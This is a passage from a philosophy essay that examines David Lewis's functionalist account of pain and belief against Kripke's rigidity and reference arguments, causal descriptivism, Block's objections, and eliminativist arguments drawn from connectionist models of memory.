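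Lewis's claim that "pain" is non-rigid doesn't answer this objection. As Soames points out, whether a general term is rigid is one question, and whether the things it applies to must have the property it names is another. "Blue" is rigid, but a blue door could have been green. We can therefore state the objection without using "pain" as the name of a type:

1. Call your present headache H, and call the particular C-fibre stimulation that Lewis identifies it with S. Both names are rigid.
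2. If H is S, then whatever could have been true of S could have been true of H.
3. S could have occurred in a brain with extra fibres that counteracted its usual effects, so that you felt pleasure.
4. Therefore, if H is S, this very headache could have occurred without hurting.

Lewis accepted this sort of conclusion. In 1994 he wrote that the state which is in fact pain might not have had that role, in which case it would not have deserved to be called "pain". It is a necessary truth that every pain is a pain, but the necessity is only verbal. Pelman compares pains to presidents. Every president is a president, but each might have lost the election. Similarly, on Lewis's view, your headache is a pain but might not have been one.

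Lewis couldn't easily have avoided the conclusion. He couldn't say that your headache is by its nature an instance of being in pain, because he held that the property is too disjunctive for any event to be essentially an instance of it. He could have identified the headache with a larger event that includes the connections that give the C-fibres their usual effects. Adding fibres would then remove the event instead of making it painless. This deals with the example above, but on Lewis's account whether a state is pain also depends on what it does in other members of the population, and they could have been different while everything in your head stayed the same.

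So Lewis can answer Kripke's argument about the type, but he has to accept what Kripke says about the individual pain and deny that it is absurd. Soames is less certain than Kripke that it is absurd. He thinks it natural to suppose that S could have occurred without pain, and less clear that his headache could have. But if pains are states that play a certain role, he sees nothing that obviously rules this out, and he finds no strong case against it in *Naming and Necessity*. He calls Kripke's arguments "inconclusive". Krakowski was more favourable to Kripke. He examined three leading objections, found none compelling, and concluded that materialists were in serious trouble, if not refuted, even if they identified only particular mental events with particular physical ones.

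Kripke's claim about the headache seems at least as secure as any of the theories it counts against. But it shows only that Lewis's view conflicts with something we find obvious, not that the view is inconsistent. Lewis thought that no state fits common-sense psychology perfectly, so he could reply that common sense is wrong about this too.

### The actual occupant

A descriptivist who wants to agree with Kripke that "pain" is rigid can change the description to "the state that actually occupies the pain role". If state C actually occupies that role, the new description picks out C in every possible situation, because "actually" refers to how things are even when we are describing how they might have been. Block notes in *The Canberra Plan Neglects Ground* that Frank Jackson allows for something similar. Jackson says that analysing a term by its causal role may give a synonym for the term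 or only fix its reference.

This proposal can explain why "Pain is C-fibre stimulation" seems contingent, with the help of what philosophers call two-dimensional semantics. The idea is that we can ask two questions about a situation in which D occupies the pain role:

- Is the sentence true of that situation, if the words mean what they actually mean? It is, because our word "pain" names C, which is C-fibre stimulation.
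- Would the sentence be true if people in that situation said it, having fixed the reference of their words as we fixed ours? It would not, because their word "pain" would name D.

We can therefore associate two propositions with the sentence. What Lewis calls the horizontal proposition is true in a situation if what the sentence actually expresses is true there. The diagonal proposition is true in a situation if what the sentence would express there is true there. In this case the horizontal proposition is necessary, but the diagonal one is contingent, and we need evidence to know it. Lewis thought this was a good way to understand identities such as the one between boiling and a certain physical process. The meaning of "boils" may depend on which process turns out to have the boiling role.

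It works less well for pain. The table shows what each account implies about two situations in which D occupies the pain role in people generally.

| What "pain" picks out | You are in D, and D makes you scream | You are in C, and C makes you giggle |
|---|---|---|
| The occupant of the role | you are in pain | you are not in pain |
| The actual occupant of the role | you are not in pain | you are in pain |
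| Whatever feels like our pains | you are in pain if D feels like them | you are in pain if C feels like them |

The middle row seems wrong. It implies that someone screaming and begging for morphine would not be in pain, because his state does not play the role of pain in us as we actually are. A defender can say that he would speak truly if he said "I am in pain", since his word would name D, but the defender still denies that he would be in pain.

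Lewis's argument about indistinguishable situations is therefore much stronger against this proposal than against Kripke. Pelman says that Lewis refuted a combination of Kripke's view of the word with Lewis's own view of the states, on which "pain" is rigid but a different state could feel exactly the same. Someone holds this combination if they accept the rigidified description and agree with Lewis that whatever state fills the role feels like pain.

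Martians also pose a problem if they actually exist, because two states then actually occupy the pain role, and the word "actually" doesn't determine which of them "pain" names. If it names the human state, Martians are never in pain. If its reference varies with the kind of creature, Martians can be in pain, but members of a merely possible species can't, because no state actually occupies the role in that species.

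A blog post, *Lewisian Semantics for Restricted Type-Identities*, says that to give the right answer about every creature, "pain" would have to apply to C in humans and to the Martian state in Martians, but not to C in Martians, where it might have some other role. We can stipulate that "pain-in-humans" rigidly names the state that actually has the pain role in humans. But then it seems that pain-in-humans occupies the role and plain pain does not, which, as the post acknowledges, contradicts some of what Lewis says. Rigidifying the description therefore gives us a rigid term for human pain, but not a satisfactory account of the ordinary word "pain".

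### What do all pains have in common?

Lewis first analyses a mental word by its role, then looks for the state that occupies that role. This method belongs to a wider programme known as the Canberra Plan. Block argues that the whole programme neglects ground. The ground of pain, in his sense, is whatever all pains have in common that makes them pains.

Block separates two claims that people call physicalism: that nothing nonphysical exists, and that what makes all pains pains is something physical. Lewis's argument supports only the first. Block imagines that some adding machines contain souls that do the adding. They would still be adding machines, because anything that adds is an adding machine, regardless of what it is made of. Likewise, if a state's role is what makes it pain, then it is pain regardless of what it is made of, even if every state with that role happens to be physical.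 Block concludes that Lewis either had no view about what makes pains pains or was a functionalist.

Block's main example is Commander Data, an android in *Star Trek*. Block stipulates that Data's states have all the causal relations that common sense recognises in ours, but that he has nothing deeper in common with us. Suppose that Data's pains nevertheless feel exactly like ours. No physical property explains the similarity, because by stipulation we share none that could. Saying that we all have either the human state or Data's state doesn't explain it either, since this only lists the two cases. Block thinks that a kind of dualism follows, though not one that involves souls. On Lewis's theory, Data would pose no problem, and Block regards that as a fault in the theory.

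Lewis could say that we and Data have the causal role in common. Block replies that this makes the ground of pain suspiciously superficial. If scientists discovered that pain makes sounds seem higher in pitch, Lewis's definition would leave out this effect because it isn't common knowledge. Block sees no reason why only the effects that people happen to know about should make a state pain.

He also doubts that causal roles tell us what things are in physics. In the physics of the 1960s, neutrons and antineutrons have the same role. Each kind annihilates the other but not its own kind, so a purely causal definition of one fits the other equally well. In a paper published after his death, Lewis discussed the similar case of positive and negative charge, and suggested that we could distinguish them by where they are found in the atoms "hereabouts". Block agrees that such a phrase may help us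 pick out the right particle, but being found near us is not what makes something a neutron.

Block is right that a description can pick something out without specifying what makes it the kind of thing it is. But in 1994 Lewis argued that mental features must have some simple pattern, since otherwise finite creatures like us couldn't keep track of them, and he thought an analysis in terms of causal roles would reveal it. If he was right, that pattern is what unites the states we call pain, and Data's pains and ours have no further similarity that needs a physical explanation. Block's objection is persuasive only if two creatures can be alike in how they feel in some way that goes beyond the roles of their states, which Kripke would accept but Lewis wouldn't.

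The objection is weaker for states without a characteristic feel. Block himself allows that being gregarious may be just a matter of function or behaviour, even if the feel of an experience is not. If belief is more like gregariousness than toothache, a shared causal role may be all that believers need to have in common.

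## Whether causal descriptions answer Kripke's cases of ignorance and error

Lewis could answer Kripke's argument about rigidity by denying that "pain" is rigid, but this doesn't help with Kripke's cases of ignorance and error. Kripke used the examples of Feynman, and of Gödel and Schmidt, against the idea that descriptions fix reference at all, and Lewis needs that idea for "belief" and "pain". Lewis replied that Kripke had refuted only theories that use descriptions of famous deeds and other distinctive features.

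### Seven ways to make descriptions more flexible

Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, again imagined a detective introducing a name. When the detective says that Jack the Ripper did various things, he is partly guessing that one person did them all and partly stipulating that the name will refer to whoever did. Kripke had also suggested that the London police introduced "Jack the Ripper" by a description, but he and Lewis disagreed about how many names could work this way. Lewis thought that descriptivism was still tenable if its defenders took seven points into account.

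The description can be rigid but doesn't have to be. Rigidity answers Kripke's modal argument, and it also helps when people attach a name to the same man by different descriptions. Suppose one detective uses "Jack the Ripper" for whoever committed the murders, another uses it for whoever wrote certain letters, and one man did both. Without rigidity, "Jack the Ripper might never have written a letter" could be true when the first detective says it and false when the second does.

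Three of the points allow descriptions to mention the speaker, particular uses of a word, and causal relations, as in "the causal source of my uses of 'beech tree'". Someone who can't tell beeches from elms can still refer to each, because his two words have different sources. This view, that the descriptions that fix reference largely mention causes, is called causal descriptivism. Kripke had heard the basic idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick, and Lewis later also cited Kroon's *Causal descriptivism* (1987).

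Two more points allow for imperfect fit and for ties between candidates, as in Lewis's later account of mental words. His example of a tie was the word "mass" in Newton's physics, which fits two quantities that later physicists distinguished. According to *Naming the Colours* (1997), a word with tied candidates refers indeterminately to both if they are very similar and to nothing if they are very different. For cases in between, it is indeterminate which of these happens.

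Finally, one story can introduce several names together, which was already Lewis's method for "pain" and "fear".

### The Gödel case with a causal description

Suppose that Schmidt did prove the theorem, and that all Ben has ever heard about Gödel is that he proved it. A causal descriptivist can explain Ben's use of the name as follows:

1. Ben associates "Gödel" with the description "the man I have heard of under the name 'Gödel'".
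2. He heard the name from a teacher, who had read it in a book, whose author had heard it from mathematicians, and so on back to the people who named Gödel as a baby.
3. Nobody in this chain used the name for Schmidt.
4. So the description fits Gödel and not Schmidt, and Ben refers to Gödel.
5. When Ben says "Gödel proved the theorem", he is therefore saying something false about Gödel, as Kripke thought.

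The same description deals with Kripke's epistemic argument. Without investigation, Ben can know only that Gödel, if he existed, is the man Ben has heard of under that name, which leaves open who proved the theorem. The description also works for Feynman, and for the man who wrongly thinks he learned "Cicero" from Jones, since it doesn't specify whom he heard the name from.

Step 4 works only if the description leaves out the proof or gives it little weight. Lewis held that the causal theory often works, that old-fashioned descriptions sometimes work better, and that the two conflict in some puzzling cases. Kripke discusses a possible example in a footnote. Someone reading the proof says, "Gödel used a diagonal argument here". Some philosophers who agreed with Kripke about the original case thought that this sentence was about whoever wrote the proof, and so was true even if Schmidt wrote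 it. Kripke replied that the speaker may in some sense be talking about Schmidt, but that the name still refers to Gödel, because the speaker would withdraw the remark on learning of the fraud. Lewis could instead give the proof more weight in this sentence. Kripke's explanation is simpler, since it doesn't make the name ambiguous.

### Objections to the causal description

Kripke required that a description used to fix reference not depend on the notion of reference in a way that can't be eliminated. He thought the British philosopher William Kneale had broken this rule by saying that "Socrates" means "the individual called 'Socrates'". If this means the individual whom I call "Socrates", we learn only that I refer to whomever I refer to. But Kripke conceded that someone could decide to use "Socrates" for whoever the Greeks called by that name. This wouldn't be circular, because it relies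 on what other people referred to.

Lewis's description relies on other people in the same way. Those people may have relied on others, but the chain has to end with somebody who used a different method. Raatikainen points out in *Theories of Reference* that a causal description is no use at a baptism, because the name doesn't refer to anything yet. This is not a serious problem for Lewis, since parents can look at their baby and give the name to "this child".

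A critic might still object that the words "heard of" bring reference into the description, since Ben has heard of Gödel only if the people he listened to were referring to Gödel. Lewis answered that anyone who wants an account of this relation should read what the causal theorists have written about it. Nozick made a similar point to Kripke. If someone can state the conditions under which a name refers to a thing, without using the notion of reference, then "the thing that meets those conditions" is a description that always picks out what the name refers to. Kripke accepted this but doubted that anyone could state the conditions. He added that such a description would be completely different from those that earlier descriptivists had in mind.

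The circularity objection therefore doesn't favour the causal theory over Lewis's. If causal theorists can eliminate the notion of reference from their account, Lewis can put the result into his description. If they can't, neither side has explained reference in other terms. Kripke could accept that, since he claimed only to offer a picture. It would be a bigger problem for Lewis, who wanted definitions that contain only words we already understand.

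Another objection is that most speakers have never thought of such a description. Raatikainen argues in *Indeterminacy and reference* that what we know about how names work comes from long observation and decades of philosophical work. He finds it implausible that our early ancestors had to accept a complicated theory of reference before they could name anything. The philosopher Frank Jackson thinks ordinary speakers know more than this suggests. He says they know that "Feynman worked at Caltech" carries information about Feynman, and that it does so because of a causal chain that began when somebody gave him the name.

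Kripke's lectures offer some support for Jackson. Kripke described the Schmidt case to an audience and expected them to see that "Gödel" would still refer to Gödel. If they could see this, they must have had some grasp of what settles the reference of a name. But they may have had only a skill, like someone who can ride a bicycle but can't explain how to balance on one. Lewis would probably have called this tacit knowledge, as he did with folk psychology. Counting more as tacit knowledge brings his view closer to the causal theory.

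Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny, who defend the causal theory, objected that causal descriptivism is parasitic on that theory. As Raatikainen explains, causal descriptivists accept that a certain causal relation connects "Gödel" with Gödel. But then the relation is enough to explain why the name refers to him, and adding that speakers associate the name with a description of the relation is redundant.

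Lewis replied that the causal theory doesn't explain how it is common knowledge that names work through causal chains, or how this depends on our conventions. He thought we could have had a different, though inconvenient, convention, on which a name refers to whoever did the deeds that people associate with it. If a community with that convention had the same history as ours, "Gödel" would refer to Schmidt there, although the same chain of speakers would lead back to Gödel. So the chain can't fully explain why our name refers to Gödel.

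This is a good reply to the claim that the chain is enough by itself, but it doesn't show that speakers need a description. The two communities could differ only in what they do, for instance in whether people take back "Gödel proved it" when they learn about Schmidt. Causal theorists also take account of what speakers think, since they require anyone who borrows a name to intend to keep its reference. According to Raatikainen, Devitt requires this intention only when someone first borrows the name, whereas descriptivism, in spirit, seems to require a description at every use. The remaining disagreement is whether Ben still needs some tacit idea of where he got the name when he says "Gödel" today, and it is hard to see what evidence could settle it.

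Lewis and Devitt also disagree about where the causal condition belongs. Stalnaker (2004), in *Lewis on Intentionality*, explains that Devitt treated it as an external constraint on what speakers' words can refer to, while Lewis put it inside the descriptions. Lewis's description works only if the speaker's words or thoughts about causes and names already refer. He admitted that describing new terms in old ones explains only how to get more reference once we have some, and he looked elsewhere for an account of how the first terms refer.

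### What Lewis needs for "pain"

Even if all these replies succeed, causal descriptions help Lewis's account of the mind less than they help his account of names. His argument for identifying pain with a neural state requires it to be true by definition that pain is whichever state has the pain role. That would not be true by definition if "pain" meant "the state I have heard of under the name 'pain'". Physiologists who found the state with that role would still have to show that it was the one people had been calling "pain". Lewis therefore needs a description that mentions the role, so he needs mental words to be less open to ignorance and error than "Gödel" is.

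Cases of ignorance and error arise just as easily for some words for mental conditions. Many people think that schizophrenia is having a split personality, which better describes what psychiatrists call dissociative identity disorder. But when someone with this belief says that his cousin has schizophrenia, he is talking about schizophrenia and is wrong about what it is. If a psychiatrist corrects him, he will not reply that he was using the word correctly for the other condition. This is a real case with the same structure as the story about Gödel and Schmidt. Other people know only that schizophrenia is "some mental illness", as the man in the street knows only that Feynman is a physicist.

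People who use "schizophrenia" in this way defer to experts, and a causal description suits them well. They can use the word for the condition they have heard of under that name, while psychiatrists use it for a condition with certain symptoms. Raatikainen notes that sometimes only experts know the description that was used to introduce a word, and that others can borrow the word without knowing that description.

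"Belief" and "pain" are different because there are no comparable experts. A neurologist knows more than Ben about what happens in the brain when people are in pain, but Ben would not ask her whether the word "pain" applies to toothache. If someone thought that believing something meant wanting it to be true, we would say that he hadn't learned the word "belief". People can use "Feynman", however, without learning what Feynman did. Lewis explained this difference by saying that the principles that define mental words are common knowledge.

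In *Naming the Colours*, Lewis found that common knowledge is not always enough. His joint definition of "red" and "experience of red" describes only a surface property and the inner state it typically causes, so every other colour and its experience fit it too. To single out red we need examples, such as British pillar boxes, and not everyone knows the same ones. He imagined that all English speakers follow either Australian football or rugby. The football followers know that the diagonal stripe on Essendon's jumper is red, but the rugby followers don't, and they have examples of their own.

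Lewis concluded that the two groups could define "red" differently and still understand each other, as long as everyone knows that each group has some definition and that the definitions agree, or nearly agree, about which things are red. Nobody has to defer to anyone else. "Pain" could work the same way. A nurse might identify pain by what her patients complain of, and a child by what happens when he grazes his knee. If both descriptions pick out the same state, the nurse and the child can discuss it even though neither knows the other's description. This makes Lewis's account less demanding than it was in 1972, when he defined mental words only by platitudes that everyone knows.

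### A Gödel case for "belief"

A Gödel case against Lewis's account of "belief" needs one state, G (for Gödel), that has the name and another, S (for Schmidt), that does what people credit G with doing. Suppose G makes people say what they believe, S guides what they do, and everyone assumes that one state does both. Ben says "There's water in the kettle" because of G, but he walks to the kettle because of S.

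This isn't yet a Gödel case, because G still does part of what we expect of a belief. Some of us would say that Ben's actions show what he really believes, and others would take his word for it. Lewis can treat G and S as two imperfect candidates. If neither fits clearly better, he can say that "belief" is indeterminate between them.

To make the case more like Kripke's, we could suppose that S is also responsible for what Ben says. Then G does nothing that a belief is supposed to do, just as Gödel did none of the work on the proof. But it is hard to see how "belief" could ever have been a name for G. People could meet Gödel and learn his name whether or not he had proved anything, but they could encounter G only through what it led people to say and do. In this version, it leads them to say and do nothing that we would explain by their beliefs.

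In the best version of the case, G guided people's speech and behaviour when they first used the word "belief", but no longer does. Suppose that an infection changed everyone's brain last night, so that S now does everything G did, and G only helps to control body temperature. This morning Ben looks into the kettle, says that there is water in it, and switches it on. If "belief" names the neural kind that people originally attached it to, Ben no longer believes that there is water in the kettle, and any beliefs he still has only help to control his body temperature. Hardly anyone would accept this. We would say that Ben believes there is water in the kettle and that S is now the state of believing it, which is what Lewis's account implies.

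A causal theorist could reply that words can change their reference. Raatikainen considers a case in which aliens secretly replace all the water on Earth with a different liquid. After a hundred years, "water" would probably refer to the new liquid, and Devitt can explain this by the many new causal links between the word and that liquid. But this change takes time, so on the morning after the aliens' visit, the liquid in the kettle would not be water, though nobody would know it. Ben, however, still has beliefs on the morning after the infection. The lack of delay suggests that whether "belief" applies to a state depends on what the state does now, not on which state people originally named.

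The case doesn't refute every causal account. If people originally attached "belief" to a functional kind, S belongs to that kind as soon as it takes over, so a causal theorist can also say that Ben has beliefs. But the case still fails as an objection to Lewis. *Causing Trouble* (2022), a reply to Michael and MacLeod, objects that they never showed that descriptivism has bad effects on theories of how concepts such as belief refer, and Kripke's examples don't show this either.

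### Which of Kripke's objections carry over

Kripke's point about ignorance partly applies to mental words. A three-year-old who says "I think so" may not know enough to distinguish believing from hoping, but she can presumably borrow the word from her parents. Raatikainen believes that people can borrow any word, even "bachelor", without knowing its description. If he is right, Lewis can't require every speaker to know the role of belief. But Lewis can still say that the word refers to whatever has the role that competent speakers know, and that children use it to refer to the same thing.

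The objection from error applies to "schizophrenia" and to individuals who have misunderstood "belief". It doesn't apply in the same way to the community's use of "belief". Everyone could be wrong about who proved the theorem and still be talking about Gödel, but we have not found a case in which one state does everything we expect of belief while "belief" names another state that does none of it. It is still possible that no state does what we expect, but that would be a different kind of error.

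The epistemic argument is weaker for the same reason. It requires us to suppose that beliefs exist but do none of what we expect of them, and the infection case suggests that we would not count such states as beliefs. We can easily suppose that one or two platitudes about belief are false, but Lewis never claimed to know each of them a priori. Kripke's worry about circularity doesn't arise for a description of the pain role, because the description mentions injuries and wincing, not what anybody calls "pain". The worry would arise if Lewis had to use the description "the state I call 'pain'" instead.

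Defenders of the causal theory can accept all of this. Raatikainen holds that the theory fits common names and words such as "gold" and "tiger" best, and that some scientific terms, perhaps including "momentum", get their meaning from a cluster of laws. If "belief" is more like "momentum" than like "gold", Kripke's account of "Gödel" and Lewis's account of "belief" can both be right.

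## Whether beliefs exist if common-sense psychology is false

Perhaps no state comes close to doing what we expect of beliefs. Eliminativists take this possibility seriously, and some conclude that nobody has ever believed or wanted anything. Stich and Ravenscroft (1994), in *What is folk psychology?*, point out that we would then also have to give up explanations such as that Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation because he wanted to abolish slavery, or because he thought it would weaken the Confederacy.

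### From a false theory to no beliefs

We can set out the eliminativist's argument as follows:

1. "Belief" is a term of folk psychology, which is a theory.
2. Folk psychology is badly mistaken.
3. A term of a badly mistaken theory refers to nothing.
4. So "belief" refers to nothing.
5. Something is a belief if and only if "belief" refers to it.
6. So there are no beliefs.

The first two premises are not enough to show that beliefs don't exist. Ptolemy was badly wrong about the planets, but Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) remark in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* that it would be something of a joke to say Copernicus and Galileo showed that the planets he was talking about don't exist.

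Premise 3 fills the gap, and it depends on descriptivism. If "belief" refers to whatever fits folk psychology closely enough, and nothing does, then it refers to nothing. On a causal account such as Lycan's, a word can refer even if the theory it belongs to is badly mistaken, so premise 3 has no support. Rejecting premise 3 doesn't prove that beliefs exist, though, because the causal chain behind the word must still lead back to a suitable kind of state.

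An eliminativist has to show that folk psychology is badly wrong, much more so than an ordinary imperfect theory. If a single mistake were enough to leave a theory's terms without reference, eliminativism would be true but trivial, because every current theory probably contains a few mistakes, and so nothing that any of them describes would exist.

### Churchland's case against folk psychology

Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, argued that folk psychology is a theory. We use it to explain and predict what people do, and explanations need laws, even rough ones. For example, anyone who fears that something is so wants it not to be so, and anyone who hopes that something is so and then discovers that it is will be pleased. Churchland compared the way physicists state laws that hold for any number in the blank in "has a mass of ... kilograms" with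 the way we state laws that hold for any proposition in the blank in "fears that ...".

An obvious objection is that Ben can just tell that he believes there is water in the kettle, without needing a theory. Churchland replied that introspection applies concepts we have learned, so it can be no more reliable than the theory those concepts come from. People once felt just as certain that they could see the heavens turning, when in fact the Earth was turning.

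Stich and Ravenscroft find a fuller answer in Sellars's myth about the genius who invented inner states, which Lewis also used. In a later stage, the genius trains his friends to report their own thoughts. He applauds when someone says "I am thinking that it will rain" and the person's behaviour supports this, and he frowns when it doesn't. Eventually they can make such reports without observing their own behaviour. The reports seem direct, but they still use the words of his theory. If the theory is bad enough, all of them are false. Even if the myth is false, it shows that sincere reports of belief can't by themselves refute eliminativism.

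Part of Churchland's evidence that folk psychology is false is that it explains almost nothing about mental illness, sleep, perceptual illusions, or how someone catches a ball on the run. It also explains learning poorly. It treats learning as acquiring and storing beliefs, but infants first have to learn how to do that.

Churchland also thought the history of folk psychology was discouraging. People once explained the weather by the wind's anger and the moon's jealousy, and they have since had to restrict such explanations to people and the higher animals. He thought that even there we are hardly better at explaining behaviour than Sophocles was. He also argued that the categories of folk psychology do not match those of neuroscience.

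Much of this shows only that folk psychology is incomplete. Churchland admitted that its failures did not yet prove it false, and a theory of why people switch on kettles can leave out sleep without being obviously wrong. The problem about learning would be more serious if folk psychology included the claim that all learning consists in acquiring beliefs, but everyone knows that children also learn skills such as walking. To support premise 2, an eliminativist needs a folk-psychological claim about beliefs that science contradicts.

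### Which belief did Clouseau use?

Ramsey, Stich and Garon argued that folk psychology takes beliefs to be functionally discrete states that have content and help to cause behaviour and other beliefs. They called this cluster of claims propositional modularity.

"Functionally discrete" means that a person can gain or lose beliefs separately, and that each belief can have effects on its own. Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten only that his car keys are in the refrigerator. In a second example, Inspector Clouseau hears a butler say that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is no longer running. He could infer from either belief that the butler is lying. Common sense assumes that there is normally a fact about whether Clouseau used one belief, the other, or both.

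Many older models of memory allowed for such facts. In one type, each remembered proposition has its own node, which links it to the concepts involved, and a psychologist can delete one node without changing the others. Connectionist models consist of simple units joined by connections of different strengths, and they learn by adjusting those strengths. In the models that worried Ramsey and colleagues, the network stores each proposition across many connections, and each connection helps to store many propositions.

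For example, one toy network has three input units, whose connections have strengths of 3, 1 and −2. Each question activates two of the units, and the network outputs "yes" if the strengths of their connections add up to more than zero.

| Question | Units switched on | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there water in the kettle? | first and second | 3 + 1 = 4 | yes |
| Is the kettle switched on? | second and third | 1 − 2 = −1 | no |
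| Is there tea in the tin? | first and third | 3 − 2 = 1 | yes |

Suppose we now teach the network that the kettle is on by strengthening the second connection from 1 to 3. The total for the second question becomes 1, so the answer changes to "yes". The other answers stay the same, but the total for the water question rises from 4 to 6 because it uses the same connection. No connection stores only the information about the water. When the network outputs "yes" to the water question, we can't pick out one part of it as the belief about water and ask whether the belief about the switch played any part in that answer.

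If human memory works like this, nothing in Clouseau's head makes it true that he used the belief about the train rather than the one about the hotel. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that if such models are right, there are no beliefs, but they said it was too early to tell whether the models are right.

One way to defend the existence of beliefs is to deny that common-sense psychology includes any claims about inner mechanisms. The philosopher Daniel Dennett often seems to hold that a creature that behaves in the right way has beliefs, whatever is going on inside it. The philosopher Andy Clark accepted that individual beliefs must be causes, but thought we could identify the active ones without finding separate states for them. On his view, we need only ask whether the person would still have acted without the belief.

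A year after the joint paper, Stich replied to Clark in *Do True Believers Exist?* with the same example. Suppose Clouseau relied on the belief about the train. Without it, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and drawn the same conclusion. The belief about the train would then fail Clark's test for being a cause, although it was one. This is a good objection to the test, but the same difficulty arises whenever a second cause would have produced the effect without the first. If two boys throw stones at a window and the first stone breaks it, the second would have broken it anyway. We need a better test for causes in that case too, but nobody concludes that the first stone didn't break the window.

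Even if beliefs are not discrete, premise 3 still requires that whatever a network has instead is too unlike a belief to count as one. Ramsey and colleagues knew of no general rule for deciding this, and admitted that the answer is bound to be a "judgment call". We have to compare what the old theory described with what the new one describes, and ask whether they differ deeply enough.

### Lewis on success and imperfect fit

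Lewis rejected premise 2. He thought folk psychology was incomplete but "largely right" as far as it went. People are physically capable of bizarre behaviour, such as pouring tea into their shoes, and folk psychology correctly predicts that they will seldom do it. Such predictions may seem uninteresting, he said, because we save our interest for the questions folk psychology can't answer.

This suggests another reason the theory has changed so little since Sophocles. People have tested it on each other for thousands of years, and it may have lasted because it works. Churchland suspected that it seems to work only because we apply it selectively and force our interpretations to fit. That may be true of many explanations we give after someone has acted, but it is harder to believe of the prediction that a stranger will stop at a red light.

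But a theory's successful predictions don't guarantee that the things it describes exist. Bishop and Stich mention the philosopher Larry Laudan's long list of theories, such as the phlogiston theory, that were successful in their time but badly false. Lewis therefore needs his second point, that a state can deserve the name "belief" without fitting folk psychology perfectly. If Clouseau has states that carry information about hotels and trains and lead him to sensible conclusions, Lewis can say that these are near enough to beliefs, even if they are not discrete.

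Lewis's comparison of belief with temperature also helps here. A kettle at 80 degrees does not contain a separate part for each degree, and if believing is a single state that relates people to propositions, Clouseau may not need a separate part for each proposition. But the comparison doesn't explain what it would be for him to use one belief and not another. Lewis would have to explain that another way, or count it among common sense's mistakes.

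Too many mistakes of this kind could make it indeterminate whether "belief" refers to anything, just as Lewis thinks it is indeterminate whether "dephlogisticated air" refers to a real gas or to nothing. There would then be no fact about whether beliefs exist, whereas eliminativists argue that they don't.

### What belongs to the definition of "belief"?

Whether the loss of discreteness would matter depends on whether "beliefs are discrete" is part of what defines "belief". Papineau (1996) argued in *Theory-Dependent Terms* that such questions often have no answer, and that this usually does no harm.

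He divided the assumptions people make about a thing into those that definitely belong to the definition of its name, those that definitely don't, and those that perhaps do. His example is "atom". Suppose the definition definitely includes the assumptions that atoms are the smallest parts of matter that chemists can separate, that each element has its own kind, and that the kinds combine in simple whole-number ratios. Perhaps it also includes the assumption that atoms have nuclei. Nobody needs to decide whether it does, because the things that satisfy the first three assumptions also have nuclei.

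We can state the general condition by writing Y(x) for "x fits all the definite assumptions" and P(x) for "x fits all the doubtful ones". The imprecision is harmless if:

∃!x Y(x) and ∃x (Y(x) ∧ P(x))

Exactly one thing fits the definite assumptions, and it also fits the doubtful ones. Any way of making the definition precise keeps all the definite assumptions and adds none, some or all of the doubtful ones. That thing fits every resulting definition because it fits all the assumptions, and nothing else does because nothing else fits the definite ones. The term therefore refers to the same thing however we make its definition precise.

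When this condition fails, the imprecision can affect whether the term refers, or what it refers to:

| What investigators find | Reference of the term | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One thing fits all the definite and doubtful assumptions | determinate | "atom" |
| One thing fits the definite assumptions but not all the doubtful ones | indeterminate between that thing and nothing | "belief", if beliefs are not discrete |
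| Several things fit the definite assumptions, and only doubtful ones would narrow them down | indeterminate between several things, and perhaps nothing | "gene", which could apply to various stretches of DNA |
| Nothing fits the definite assumptions | none | "phlogiston" |

Papineau did not think the connectionists were right about the mind. But if they were, and if it is unsettled whether discreteness is part of the definition of belief, he thought it would be indeterminate whether there are beliefs. We could then refine the definition to include discreteness or leave it out, and he doubted that anything would make one choice correct. Physicists, for instance, once thought that heat and electricity were both fluids. After giving up both ideas, they concluded that there is no caloric, the supposed fluid of heat, but they still say that there is electricity.

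Papineau suspected that such differences have more to do with the scientists than with the words. Scientists keep a tradition's vocabulary when they want to continue it, and say that its subject matter doesn't exist when they want to break with it. This doesn't threaten scientific truth, because we still use evidence to determine whether heat is a fluid, and the choice affects only which sentence we use to report the result.

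Under Lewis's cluster definition, a state qualifies if most of the platitudes are true of it, no matter which ones. Papineau preferred to rank the platitudes by importance and leave it vague how high a state must score. He also suggested testing whether an assumption is part of a definition by asking speakers what they would say if it turned out to be false. If they are sure that the thing would still exist, the assumption is probably not part of the definition.

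He was less worried about merely possible cases, because he thought science could ignore whether something without a nucleus could have been an atom. With "belief", though, we care about creatures unlike ourselves. Suppose human beliefs turn out to be discrete but a Martian's memory works like the toy network. The imprecision would then be harmless when we talk about Ben, but it might leave no answer to whether the Martian believes anything.

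### Stich changes his mind

In their joint paper, Stich and his colleagues looked for a theory of reference between the strictest descriptivism, on which few terms refer, and Lycan's causal account, on which nearly all do. By 1991 Stich thought there was no correct account of reference for the terms of seriously mistaken theories.

Stich argued that philosophers test theories of reference against people's intuitions, as when they ask whether "Jonah" would refer to a man who was never swallowed by a fish. On his view, a theory of reference therefore describes the unstated principles behind those intuitions. People developed these principles for everyday use, so we shouldn't expect them to cover every strange case. Stich suggested imagining that scientists replace the claims of a theory you accept one at a time, and asking at each step whether its main term still refers to anything. He found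 that most people who tried this stopped having clear intuitions at some point. He admitted that he had too little data to make a persuasive case. He later described an informal survey in which people disagreed about Democritus's atoms, but it added only a little more data.

If he was right, the worse folk psychology turns out to be, the less our intuitions settle whether "belief" refers. This is a problem for eliminativists, because successfully defending premise 2 would leave their conclusion neither true nor false.

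Stich also argued, more radically, that even a clear answer would not matter. The chain that connects "Rebecca" with his daughter is quite unlike the chains that connect "water" with water or "quark" with quarks. He thought these chains had nothing important in common except that we intuitively count them all as reference. We could have grouped chains slightly differently and had another relation, reference*. "Belief" might then refer to nothing but refer* to many things, and Stich could not see why anyone should prefer one relation to the other.

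He gave up this second argument. Cohnitz recounts that the philosophers John Searle and Christopher Gauker persuaded him that it proved too much. If it worked, it would also show that whether black holes exist is an uninteresting question, since black holes exist if and only if "black hole" refers to something. Papineau likewise accepted only the argument from unclear intuitions, which doesn't make the question about black holes uninteresting as long as our theory of them is not badly mistaken.

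### The flight to reference

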